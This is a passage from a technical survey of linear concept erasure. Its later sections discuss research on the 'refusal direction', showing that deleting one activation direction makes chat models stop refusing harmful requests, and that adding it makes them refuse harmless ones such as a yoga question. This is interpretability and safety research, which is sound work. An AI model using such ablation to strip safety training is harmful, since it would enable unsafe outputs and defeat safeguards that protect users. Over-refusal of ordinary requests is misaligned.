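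If the compensation comes from fixed connections, it should depend on which components are removed and not just on how much harm the removal does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) provides evidence for this. After the three attention heads that mainly perform a task were removed, their backups could be identified with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40. Deleting random directions may therefore fail to reproduce the compensation that follows a real erasure, even if it does the same harm.

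## A concept that is correlated with the task

An eraser is especially likely to damage a task when the task's labels are correlated with the concept, as professions are with gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that a probe trained to predict the concept will then rely partly on task features, even when the concept's own features are enough to predict it. Projecting out the probe's direction therefore damages the task and leaves part of the concept in place.

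### Why a probe for gender also uses profession

Kumar and colleagues assume conditions that should favour the probe. The activations store the concept and the task in separate coordinates, and the concept coordinates alone can classify every training example correctly. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression on separable data approaches the same boundary if training runs long enough.

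A "clean" probe uses only the concept coordinates. The remaining assumption is that the task coordinates also separate the two concept classes among the examples nearest to this probe's boundary. This need not hold for the rest of the data.

Under these assumptions, and with activations centred on zero, the maximum-margin probe always puts some weight on the task coordinates. The proof is to tilt the clean probe towards the task coordinates by a small angle t. This reduces the contribution of the concept coordinates by a fraction of about t²/2 but adds a contribution from the task coordinates proportional to t. For small t the gain is larger than the loss, so all of the nearest examples move farther from the boundary. The other examples start beyond the clean probe's margin and stay beyond it if t is small enough, so the tilted probe has a wider margin.

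A numerical example has six groups of equal size. The profession coordinate is 2 for nurses and −2 for surgeons, and the gender coordinate is positive for women and negative for men.

| Group | Profession, gender | Profession after one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses, weak gender signal | (2, 2) | 0.32 |
| Female nurses, strong gender signal | (2, 5) | −1.12 |
| Female surgeons | (−2, 5) | −3.68 |
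| Male nurses | (2, −5) | 3.68 |
| Male surgeons, strong gender signal | (−2, −5) | 1.12 |
| Male surgeons, weak gender signal | (−2, −2) | −0.32 |

A probe that uses only the gender coordinate has a margin of 2. The maximum-margin probe points along (0.6, 0.8), which is 37° away from the gender axis, and has a margin of 2.8.

In this example, a profession classifier that labels everyone with a positive profession coordinate a nurse is always right and does not use gender. Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) turns the profession coordinate m into 0.64m − 0.48p, where p is the gender coordinate. The same classifier then labels half of the female nurses as surgeons but still labels every male nurse correctly, so an edit meant to remove gender has introduced a gender bias.

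### What later rounds can and cannot repair

Kumar and colleagues prove this for INLP. After the first projection, the task coordinates depend on the concept and the concept coordinates depend on the task. In the extreme case where the probe uses only task coordinates, which they consider very unlikely, the projection damages the task information and leaves the concept information intact.

They also prove that later rounds cannot reverse the mixing, because a projection has no inverse. This is a weak argument, since it applies equally to a projection that deletes only gender. In the example, though, the damage is permanent. All six groups now lie on a single line, and each group's position on it depends on both profession and gender. A new probe can still guess gender correctly for two thirds of the people, so INLP runs a second round. This deletes the only remaining dimension, and every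 activation becomes zero.

According to the last part of the theorem, enough rounds can do this to any activation. The number of dimensions is finite, and each round removes another one as long as the new probe's direction is not a linear combination of the earlier ones. In practice, INLP may stop before then.

### Experiments on classifiers that ignore the concept

To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept could not help with the task, such as tweets written only by women when the concept was gender. Erasing the concept should not harm such a classifier. They froze each classifier and ran about 20 rounds of INLP on data in which the task and concept labels agreed for a chosen share of examples, κ. When κ is 0.5, the labels are uncorrelated, and when κ is 1, they always agree.

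| Data | Task | Concept | Task accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | 50% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Synthetic text | Does the text contain number words? | Length | 50% for every κ |

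Guessing gives 50% on all four tasks. On the synthetic text, accuracy fell in fewer rounds when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy drops does not avoid the problem. On the synthetic text with κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped in the seventh round. By then, changing a text's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not used length. When Kumar and colleagues retrained the classifier after every round, accuracy first dropped in the ninth round, and the effect of length was about 10 points. Retraining also reduced the eventual loss of accuracy, but the loss still exceeded 20% when κ was above 0.8.

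These results are a problem for amnesic probing, because performance dropped even though the classifiers were not using the concept.

However, the experiments on real text do not quite match the theorem, which assumes that the activations contain the concept in full. These activations seem to have contained hardly any of it. With κ = 0.5, the first probe was right only about 50% of the time. At higher values of κ, the probe could succeed only by using the task features, so any method that stops linear probes from predicting the concept would have to delete those features too. The damage therefore comes partly from the goal of linear guardedness, and a better probe would not have prevented it.

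The activations in these experiments shrank over the rounds but did not reach zero. Kumar and colleagues suggest that they also contained features that were unrelated to the concept and that INLP therefore did not target.

### How far the argument reaches mean projection and LEACE

Mean projection and LEACE do not train a probe, so the theorem does not cover them. But the class-mean gap can also include task features. If women differ from men by the same vector g in every profession, the gap is

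δ = g + βτ.

Here τ is the difference between nurses and surgeons of the same gender, and β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. He et al. derive a more general version in terms of covariances.

In the example, two thirds of the women and one third of the men are nurses, so β is 1/3. The gap, (1.33, 8), is 9° from the gender axis, compared with 37° for the maximum-margin probe. After mean projection, the profession classifier still classifies everyone correctly, but its scores now depend on gender.

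Balancing the data also helps mean projection more than it helps INLP. If there were twice as many female surgeons and male nurses, β would be zero and the class-mean gap would lie along the gender axis. The maximum-margin probe would not change, because it depends on where the nearest examples are, not how many there are.

When the activations contain the task but not the concept, as they roughly did in the experiments on real text, mean projection is the more damaging method. Here g is zero and δ = βτ, so one projection deletes the whole difference between the task classes. No linear classifier can then perform the task better than a constant guess, however weak the correlation was. LEACE deletes the same direction, with the same effect. With real data, sampling error would change the direction of the estimated gap and probably leave some of the task intact, especially when the correlation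 is weak.

### An eraser that protects the task

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose to protect the task explicitly. Their method, SPLICE (later renamed SPLINCE), looks for the matrix P that changes the activations least while meeting two conditions:

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

Σ_xz is the covariance of the activations with the concept, and Σ_xy is their covariance with the task label. The first condition is linear guardedness, which LEACE also imposes. The second keeps the difference between the average activations of the task classes unchanged.

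The solution is an oblique projection that deletes the same directions as LEACE but moves the points into a different subspace that contains Σ_xy. This is impossible if the covariances with the task and the concept point in the same direction, so SPLICE could not preserve the task information when the task's features are the only source of information about the concept.

The next table gives the profession coordinate of nurses in the example after each edit.

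| Edit | Female nurses, strong gender signal | Male nurses | All nurses, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One round of INLP | −1.12 | 3.68 | 0.96 |
| Mean projection | 1.14 | 2.76 | 1.84 |
| LEACE | 1.09 | 2.64 | 1.76 |
| SPLICE | 1.24 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

SPLICE restores the average but does not make the scores of female and male nurses equal. After mean projection, LEACE or SPLICE, the profession coordinate is a multiple of 6m − p, and the three methods differ only in the multiple.

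### Why refitting removes the difference

This is a special case of a theorem by Holstege and colleagues. Suppose two projections delete the same subspace, and we fit a new linear model to the output of each. If the loss has a unique minimum and the fit has no penalty on the size of the weights, the two models make identical predictions for every input.

This is because an invertible linear map turns the output of one projection into the output of the other. So for any weights a model uses on the first output, there are weights that give the same scores on the second. In the example, a model fitted after LEACE needs slightly larger weights than one fitted after SPLICE. The theorem covers mean projection, SAL, LEACE and SPLICE for a two-class concept, since all four delete the class-mean gap. It does not cover INLP, which generally deletes other directions.

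The choice of eraser still matters if nobody refits the model, as in the earlier comparison of LEACE with mean projection. It also matters if the new model is fitted with a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the model rely more on features that need only small weights, and which features these are depends on the eraser.

Holstege and colleagues tested a penalised fit on the Bias in Bios biographies. They varied how strongly being a professor was correlated with being a man, then measured accuracy on test data without that correlation. As the correlation grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL, both overall and in the group with the lowest accuracy. By the theorem, this advantage must come from how the penalty acts on the edited activations, not from additional linear information about the task.

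They also tested language models without refitting, by editing the last layer of three Llama models. The models completed sentences about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that". They aimed to remove stereotypes, such as the link between plumbers and men, while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how many times larger the odds of "he" over "she" became when a profession's factual score rose by one unit.

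| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

With all three methods, the corresponding figure for stereotypes, where 1 would mean no effect, fell from 3.59–3.98 to 0.79–0.88. SPLICE therefore removed stereotypes about as well as the others and kept more of the factual effect. But it still changed the factual effect, which became more than one and a half times as large as before in both Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the next step of the network will use it in the same way. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers, and that protecting the covariance can require large changes to the activations.

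### Why a guarded concept stays readable within a class

The erasers discussed so far in this section make the concept unpredictable across a whole dataset. In November 2026, He and colleagues examined what someone who already knows the task label can still learn about the concept.

Their main example is a hospital that shares activations computed from chest X-rays. Recipients are allowed to use them to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but should not learn whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. Tubes are a common treatment for a pneumothorax, so the two labels are strongly correlated. In the 19,237 images, 88% of those with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so β is about 0.77.

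He and colleagues prove that linear guardedness then forces a choice. Suppose a linear score for the diagnosis reveals nothing more about the tube. Its average is g₁ for every group of patients with a pneumothorax and g₀ for every group without one, whether or not they have tubes. The averages for patients with and without tubes must then differ by

β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average. So a guarded score that still separates them must differ between patients with the same diagnosis, depending on whether they have a tube. The biographies are one case of this problem, since erasing gender across the whole dataset left a gap within professions. The problem also applies to SPLICE, which is designed to keep the difference between the task classes.

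### The test on chest X-rays

He and colleagues fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained attackers on a second group to detect the tube, and tested them on a third. The table gives the results for RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. Each score is the chance that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The rows marked "same diagnosis" compare only pairs of images with the same diagnosis, and the attacker is given that diagnosis. TC-LEACE is the remedy He and colleagues propose.

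| What the classifier detects | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

In the LEACE column, an attacker could still tell who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771. An ordinary privacy check would miss this, because the best attacker on all images scored only 0.804, below the 0.886 that someone could score by knowing only the diagnosis.

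Most of that figure depends on nonlinear attackers, which LEACE is not designed to stop. Part of the linear attacker's 0.606 comes from fitting the eraser on different patients. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same activations that the hospital would release, a linear attacker scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. The leakage their theorem predicts therefore occurs here, but it is modest.

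The damage to the task was larger. The linear classifier's score for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from comparing patients with tubes to patients without them. Before the edit, a pneumothorax was easier to detect if the patient had a tube, and afterwards it was harder.

He and colleagues derived a formula for this part of the loss. In the simplest case, guardedness multiplies the separation between diagnoses by 1 − β for pairs that follow the correlation (a pneumothorax with a tube compared with neither) and by 1 + β for the opposite pairs. Pairs that follow the correlation are more common, so the classifier loses more than it gains. In a second study, on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, a version of the formula using scores measured after the edit predicted the loss to within 0.003 on average.

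One existing defence, like Oracle LEACE, subtracts the part of each activation that the label predicts. It made the leakage worse, raising a nonlinear attacker's score within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. The formula for δ suggests why. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube shifts the activations by g, but the defence subtracts g + βτ, which leaves a new difference of −βτ between patients with and without tubes.

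### Erasing the concept within each class

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) computes the average difference between patients with and without tubes twice, once among patients with a pneumothorax and once among the rest, and deletes both directions with the LEACE formula. This gives a single map that can be applied to new images whose diagnosis is unknown.

In the example with nurses and surgeons, the gap between women and men is (0, 8.5) in both professions, so TC-LEACE changes only the gender coordinate, and the profession classifier gives everyone the same score as before. A new probe can still predict gender from profession with two-thirds accuracy. TC-LEACE is designed to allow this, so it does not satisfy linear guardedness over the whole dataset and would be the wrong choice for hiding gender from someone who does not know the profession.

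On the X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 and left about as much leakage within each diagnosis as LEACE did. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the released activations, the linear attacker's scores within the two diagnoses were 0.502 and 0.483, about chance. The protection was weaker for new patients. Very few patients had a tube without a pneumothorax, so He and colleagues had to estimate one of the two directions from about 100 positive examples in 768 dimensions.

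The advantage also depends on a strong correlation. For the most strongly correlated third of the attribute pairs in the photographs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss from comparisons across groups, but it made almost no difference for the other pairs. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for a large benefit in a realistic setting therefore comes only from one pair of labels from one hospital.

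## The refusal direction in chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in many models deleting a single direction from the activations removes most of this behaviour. Researchers judge this deletion mainly by how the model behaves afterwards. When they erase gender or race, they mainly check whether a probe can still detect it in the activations. A model may stop refusing harmful requests even though a probe can still identify those requests from its activations.

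### The finding of 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones. They took the difference between the two averages, a class-mean gap, at one layer and one position in the text. They then removed the direction of this gap, r, from the activations at all layers and positions, using the same formula as before, x′ = x − (r·x)r.

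"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the refusal direction from their activations sharply reduced refusal rates, and a separate classifier found unsafe content in the answers. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

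Arditi and colleagues computed many such gaps and kept the one that worked best, judged partly by its effect on refusal. They use the name "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does, and note that it may represent something else, such as harm or danger.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) repeated the deletion in four smaller models, which had refused between 71% and 91% of harmful requests. Afterwards, 99.5% to 100% of these requests were no longer refused. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the deletion lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 47.5%.

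### What else the deletion changed

Arditi and colleagues measured collateral damage with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC (science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
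| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores on the first three tests hardly changed. Arditi and colleagues also measured language-model loss on ordinary text and on the models' own answers. They concluded that deleting the direction disturbs a model less than adding it does, but that does not show that deleting it is harmless.

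Even with LEACE, erasing part of speech from every layer did far more damage than removing the refusal direction. That edit removed 17 dimensions per layer instead of one, and ordinary text depends on grammar much more than on refusal. The refusal direction may also carry little other information. In OLMo-3, one of the models Reblitz-Richardson studied, it is one of the directions along which the activations vary least.

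The drop on TruthfulQA is harder to interpret. Arditi and colleagues suggest that a model that no longer refuses would naturally answer many of the questions differently, because they concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. But close to half of the drop was unnecessary. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests. The directions they found had a similar effect on refusal, but the average drop on TruthfulQA over seven models was 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the class-mean gap.

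General benchmarks can also miss the loss of a specific ability. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested whether models notice when someone else has written the opening of their answer. It compared how often they described ordinary answers as intended with how often they said the same of answers with planted openings. In Gemma-3-27B, deleting a random direction left an average gap of 17.6 points, close to the original, but deleting the refusal direction left a gap of only 2.4 points. In Qwen3-14B, deleting a random direction did about as much harm as deleting the refusal direction. MMLU scores still stayed within 2.1% of the original in all six models tested.

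In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the deletion also lowered accuracy on moral judgment questions from 75% to 60.4%, while random deletions left it at about 74.7%. In OLMo-3, moral judgment barely changed.

### How much of the gap the deletion removes

Arditi and colleagues measured the gap between the two class averages at one layer and position. Deleting the gap's direction there is a mean projection. If nothing else changed, this would make the two averages equal, and no linear probe could do better than a constant guess on the data used for the fit. But they also delete the same direction at earlier layers, which changes the activations that reach this layer. As with concept scrubbing, a gap computed in the unedited network may no longer be the right one to remove.

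At other layers and positions, the gap between harmful and harmless requests may point in a different direction from r. By the sine formula, deleting r leaves 31% of the gap if the cosine between the two directions is 0.95, and 60% if it is 0.8. Deleting r again at the next layer removes only what that layer has added along r. It does not reduce the part that was left, because that part is already at right angles to r. Concept scrubbing avoids this limitation by fitting a new eraser at each layer.

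Deleting r everywhere still affects behaviour more reliably than deleting a direction at one layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) deleted a harmfulness direction at a single layer of two models, and the models' refusal rate on disguised harmful requests fell only from about 94% to 60%. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction at one layer of OLMo-3, the model refused 78 of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. It newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. Five random directions changed none of its decisions, so the refusal direction clearly affected which requests the model refused, but deleting it at one layer did not stop the model from refusing. Later layers may compensate for the deletion, which could explain part of this.

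### Setting the component to zero instead of its average

Directional ablation sets the component along the refusal direction r to zero for every input. Zero is an arbitrary choice unless the component is usually near zero. Suppose the component averages 6 for harmless requests and 10 for harmful ones. Setting it to zero moves the harmless average by 6, more than the gap of 4 between the classes. Setting it to the overall average, which is 8 if the classes are equally common, moves each class's average by 2. Setting it to 6 leaves the harmless average unchanged.

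All three edits remove the same gap, and a new linear probe with a constant term would perform equally well after any of them. But they can affect the next layer differently, because nobody has retrained its weights. SAL had the same problem when it erased part of speech from LLaMA, since it also shifted the overall average of the activations.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, tested a recurrent language model, which processes text with a running memory instead of attention. Setting the component along the refusal direction to zero made the model produce strings of meaningless characters. When they instead used the average on harmless prompts as the reference point, the model wrote coherent text. They report that zeroing the component was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

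They also tried LEACE in preliminary experiments, but it did not give them more consistent control over refusal and often made control worse. They do not explain why. LEACE may have performed poorly because it has to estimate a large covariance matrix, which a small set of prompts cannot determine well. It also minimises the change to the activations, which need not minimise the change to the model's behaviour.

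### When the deletion equals LEACE

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that deleting the class-mean direction is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

The proof follows from the LEACE formula. With an identity covariance matrix, whitening changes nothing, so W = I. The covariance between the activations and the label is p(1 − p)δ, which points along the class-mean gap. LEACE then becomes

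r(x) = x − (s·x)s,

where s is δ scaled to length 1. The zero mean removes the constant term, and the identity covariance makes the oblique projection orthogonal.

For a two-class concept, somewhat weaker conditions are enough. The overall mean must have no component along δ, and the activations' component along δ must be uncorrelated with every component perpendicular to δ. The first condition makes the deleted component average zero. The second means that the other components cannot help predict it, so LEACE puts nothing in its place.

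The covariance matrix of real activations is far from the identity. Reblitz-Richardson measured the activations' participation ratio, which estimates the number of dimensions over which variance is spread. If the covariance matrix were the identity, this ratio would equal the full number of dimensions, which is in the thousands, but it was between about 9 and 15 at the point where the reply is determined in four chat models.

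The choice between the two formulas may matter little when the component is subtracted once, but a lot when a large multiple of it is subtracted. Gaintseva and colleagues compared the formulas in Llama-2-7B by subtracting multiples of the component to make the model less toxic. They then scored how well the model still handled four unrelated topics, on a scale from 0 to 10. The original model scored 8.46, and the score stayed near that with both formulas when they subtracted three times the component. At five times, it fell to 3.11 with the plain formula but stayed at 8.47 with LEACE.

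### One direction or several?

The method of Arditi and colleagues can produce only one direction at a given layer and position, because it takes the difference between the average activations of two classes. Their experiments show that deleting one such direction is often enough to change behaviour, but they do not rule out other refusal directions in the model.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found what they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction you can make by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular vectors, and deleting any of them should reduce refusal. The cones had up to five dimensions, though the weakest directions in the larger cones often had little effect.

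A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if its decision depends on only one direction. Suppose a model refuses when the score g·x is above 8, where x is the activation and g = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A harmful request with the activation (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 10. Deleting any one coordinate lowers the score to 7.5, so the model answers. Deleting any direction that is a non-negative combination of the coordinate directions lowers the score at least as much, so these directions form a four-dimensional cone, even though the decision depends only on g.

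Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether perpendicular directions are independent. Within one layer, deleting one leaves the component along the other unchanged. But when they deleted a refusal direction perpendicular to the class-mean gap, activations in later layers also aligned less with the gap direction. Deleting the gap direction likewise reduced later alignment with the perpendicular one. The nonlinear steps between layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another.

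They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if deleting either one doesn't change the activation's cosine with the other at any layer. They found several directions that nearly pass this test and still affect refusal, each more weakly than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four of them together reduced refusal more than deleting the class-mean gap, but deleting several class-mean gaps from different layers did not.

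This is good evidence that the class-mean gap is not the only direction that matters. Wollschläger and colleagues interpret it as evidence for separate mechanisms, but it supports that claim less strongly. In the example above, deleting the first coordinate leaves the second at 5. If the activation also has large components unrelated to refusal, the cosines hardly change, so the two coordinates nearly pass the test. Deleting both also lowers the score further than deleting one, even though all four coordinates contribute to a single decision.

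### Eleven kinds of refusal

A better test for separate mechanisms is whether deleting different directions affects different refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models. The refused requests included unsafe ones, such as requests for help with a crime, as well as incomplete questions, requests the model could not carry out, and harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With 11 kinds of refusal and one harmless class, the average activations can differ in up to 11 independent directions.

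Pairs of directions from the harmless average to the different refusal averages typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal are geometrically distinct. But ten of the 11 directions start from the average of the same harmless prompts. If three averages are equally far apart, the lines from one to the other two meet at 60°, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Cosines in this range would arise even if the refusal averages had nothing special in common. They also do not rule out a shared component.

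The deletions are more informative. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts, pooled over all kinds, that each model no longer refused.

| Deleted direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of refusal, range over 11 kinds | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues attribute the success of the mixed direction to a component that all kinds of refusal share. The mixed direction would have some advantage from geometry alone. If all the directions had equal length and every pair had a cosine of 0.5, deleting one would leave 87% of each of the other gaps, while deleting their average would leave 67% of every gap. A reduction of one third seems too small to stop most refusals, unless refusal depends mainly on the part that the average removes. The results therefore support a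 shared component, though it may include anything that distinguishes the harmless prompts from all the others.

Joad and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with the table. Deleting a general safety direction made refusals collapse in several safety categories, while 30% to 50% of non-safety requests were still refused. In the table's pooled test, deleting the same direction stopped only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. The difference may come from how they chose the prompts.

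Most of the 11 directions, when added, made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The main exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had a weaker effect in Llama 3 and hardly changed how often Qwen refused. Otherwise, the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model is not human. To look for the source of these differences, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few.

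*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a clearer separation in Gemma 2 9B. Removing features aligned with one part of the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left it at 100% on questions about the model. Removing features aligned with another part lowered the rate to 35% on questions about the model but only to 95% on harmful requests. Removing random features had no such effect.

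The second result is partly a change of style. A simple word-matching test showed fewer refusals, but when a language model classified the answers, most of the lost refusals turned out to be evasive replies. The share of evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of the answers were neither refusals nor evasive. The two parts of the direction thus affect different requests, but only the first clearly determines whether the model complies.

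### INLP and the single direction

If refusal occupied several directions, INLP might remove it more completely than projecting out only the difference between class means. The only direct comparison appears to be Rocchetti's preliminary project report, *Removing refusal in LLMs* (2026), which covers five models with up to 8 billion parameters. INLP generally removed refusal but did not consistently do better than the single-direction method, and it made two models noticeably worse at predicting text. Rocchetti concludes that the extra directions add more noise than signal.

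The first direction that INLP found was close to the class-mean gap. This is surprising because one round of INLP hardly affected a probe for gender in the biographies. Regularisation may explain the difference. If a classifier starts from a constant guess, moving its weights along the class-mean gap lowers its loss fastest. A strong penalty on large weights keeps the classifier near this starting point, so its final direction stays near the gap. Rocchetti notes that the results are sensitive to this penalty and to the number of rounds, so they may not show INLP at its best.

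### Whether harmful requests remain recognisable

A model can stop refusing without losing the information that a request is harmful. Suppose that, at some layer, harmful and harmless requests differ on average by 3 in one coordinate and by 4 in another, and that refusal depends only on how later layers use the second coordinate. Deleting that coordinate removes the basis for refusal and shrinks the distance between the averages from 5 to 3. The cosine between the deleted direction and the difference between the averages is 0.8. If both coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 within each class, the accuracy of the best linear probe falls only from 99.4% to 93.3%.

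Several experiments suggest that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified a direction for each. Adding the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of whether the instruction was harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge at some layers and reported the same structure in five model families.

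Recognising harmful requests and refusing them also seem to arise at different stages of training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that linear probes can already detect harmful requests in base models, which have not received chat training. Chat models add a stronger and more specific signal for refusal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models and found that they worked about as well on later versions, although the direction had rotated by up to 35°.

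By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson computed the gap for refusal in the base version of OLMo-3 and found that its cosine with the chat version's refusal direction was only 0.155, an angle of about 81°. This fits the idea that chat training builds a new refusal mechanism on top of an older representation of harm, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

Removing the refusal direction also leaves a model's knowledge intact. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two models multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics and found that removing the direction left the probabilities of the answer letters essentially unchanged.

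None of these experiments directly tests whether directional ablation removes information about a request's harmfulness. A direct test would require deleting the refusal direction and then training a new probe at each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests. In the closest result, from Reblitz-Richardson, a linear probe could still distinguish moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy after the deletion had lowered OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25% to zero on one set of requests. But moral content is a different concept from the harmfulness of a request.

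The direct test would also need prompts that separate harmfulness from harmful-sounding wording. The probes trained on base models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to wording. A probe that succeeds after the deletion might likewise be detecting words such as "bomb", which the model must still represent to answer the prompt.

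## Several concepts removed one after another

Joad and colleagues compared refusal directions and found that they overlapped, typically with cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. When two concepts' directions overlap like this and both come from the original activations, deleting one after the other completely removes only the first concept.

### Two directions with a cosine of 0.6

Let a and b be the directions of the class-mean gaps for two concepts, A and B, each scaled to length 1, with a·b = 0.6. For simplicity, suppose the gaps themselves are also 1 unit long. Deleting a from every activation changes the two gaps to

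A: a − (a·a)a = 0

B: b − (a·b)a = b − 0.6a.

A's gap is gone. B's gap has shrunk to √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 and no longer points along b. Deleting b then leaves

(b − 0.6a) − 0.64b = −0.6(a − 0.6b),

which is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 units long. So 48% of B's gap remains, even though the last deletion targeted B. The reverse order leaves 48% of A's gap and none of B's.

Even this figure overstates how useful the second deletion is. After the first deletion, every activation is at right angles to a. Because b is not at right angles to a, no two of these activations differ only along b, so the second projection never maps two different activations to the same point. It only shrinks one of the remaining directions to 60% of its length, and a new probe can undo that with larger weights. Suppose the averages of B's two classes are 4 units apart, and each class is normally distributed with variance 1 in every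 direction. The best linear probe is right 97.7% of the time before any edit, 94.5% after deleting a, and still 94.5% after deleting b as well.

Subtracting both components at once is no better:

x′ = x − (a·x)a − (b·x)b.

This subtracts the shared part twice. B's gap becomes −0.6a and A's becomes −0.6b. No dimension disappears, so a new probe can recover both concepts as accurately as before.

| Procedure | A's gap left | B's gap left | Dimensions removed |
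|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a, then b | 0% | 48% | 1 |
| Delete b, then a | 48% | 0% | 1 |
| Subtract both components at once | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Delete a, then B's new gap | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Delete the plane that contains a and b | 0% | 0% | 2 |

The same algebra applies to LEACE after whitening, so the cosine that matters there is the one between the whitened gaps.

### Alternating projections

If one repeats the two deletions in turn, each further sweep multiplies B's remaining gap by 0.6² = 0.36, so 17% remains after the second sweep, 6% after the third and less than 1% after the fifth.

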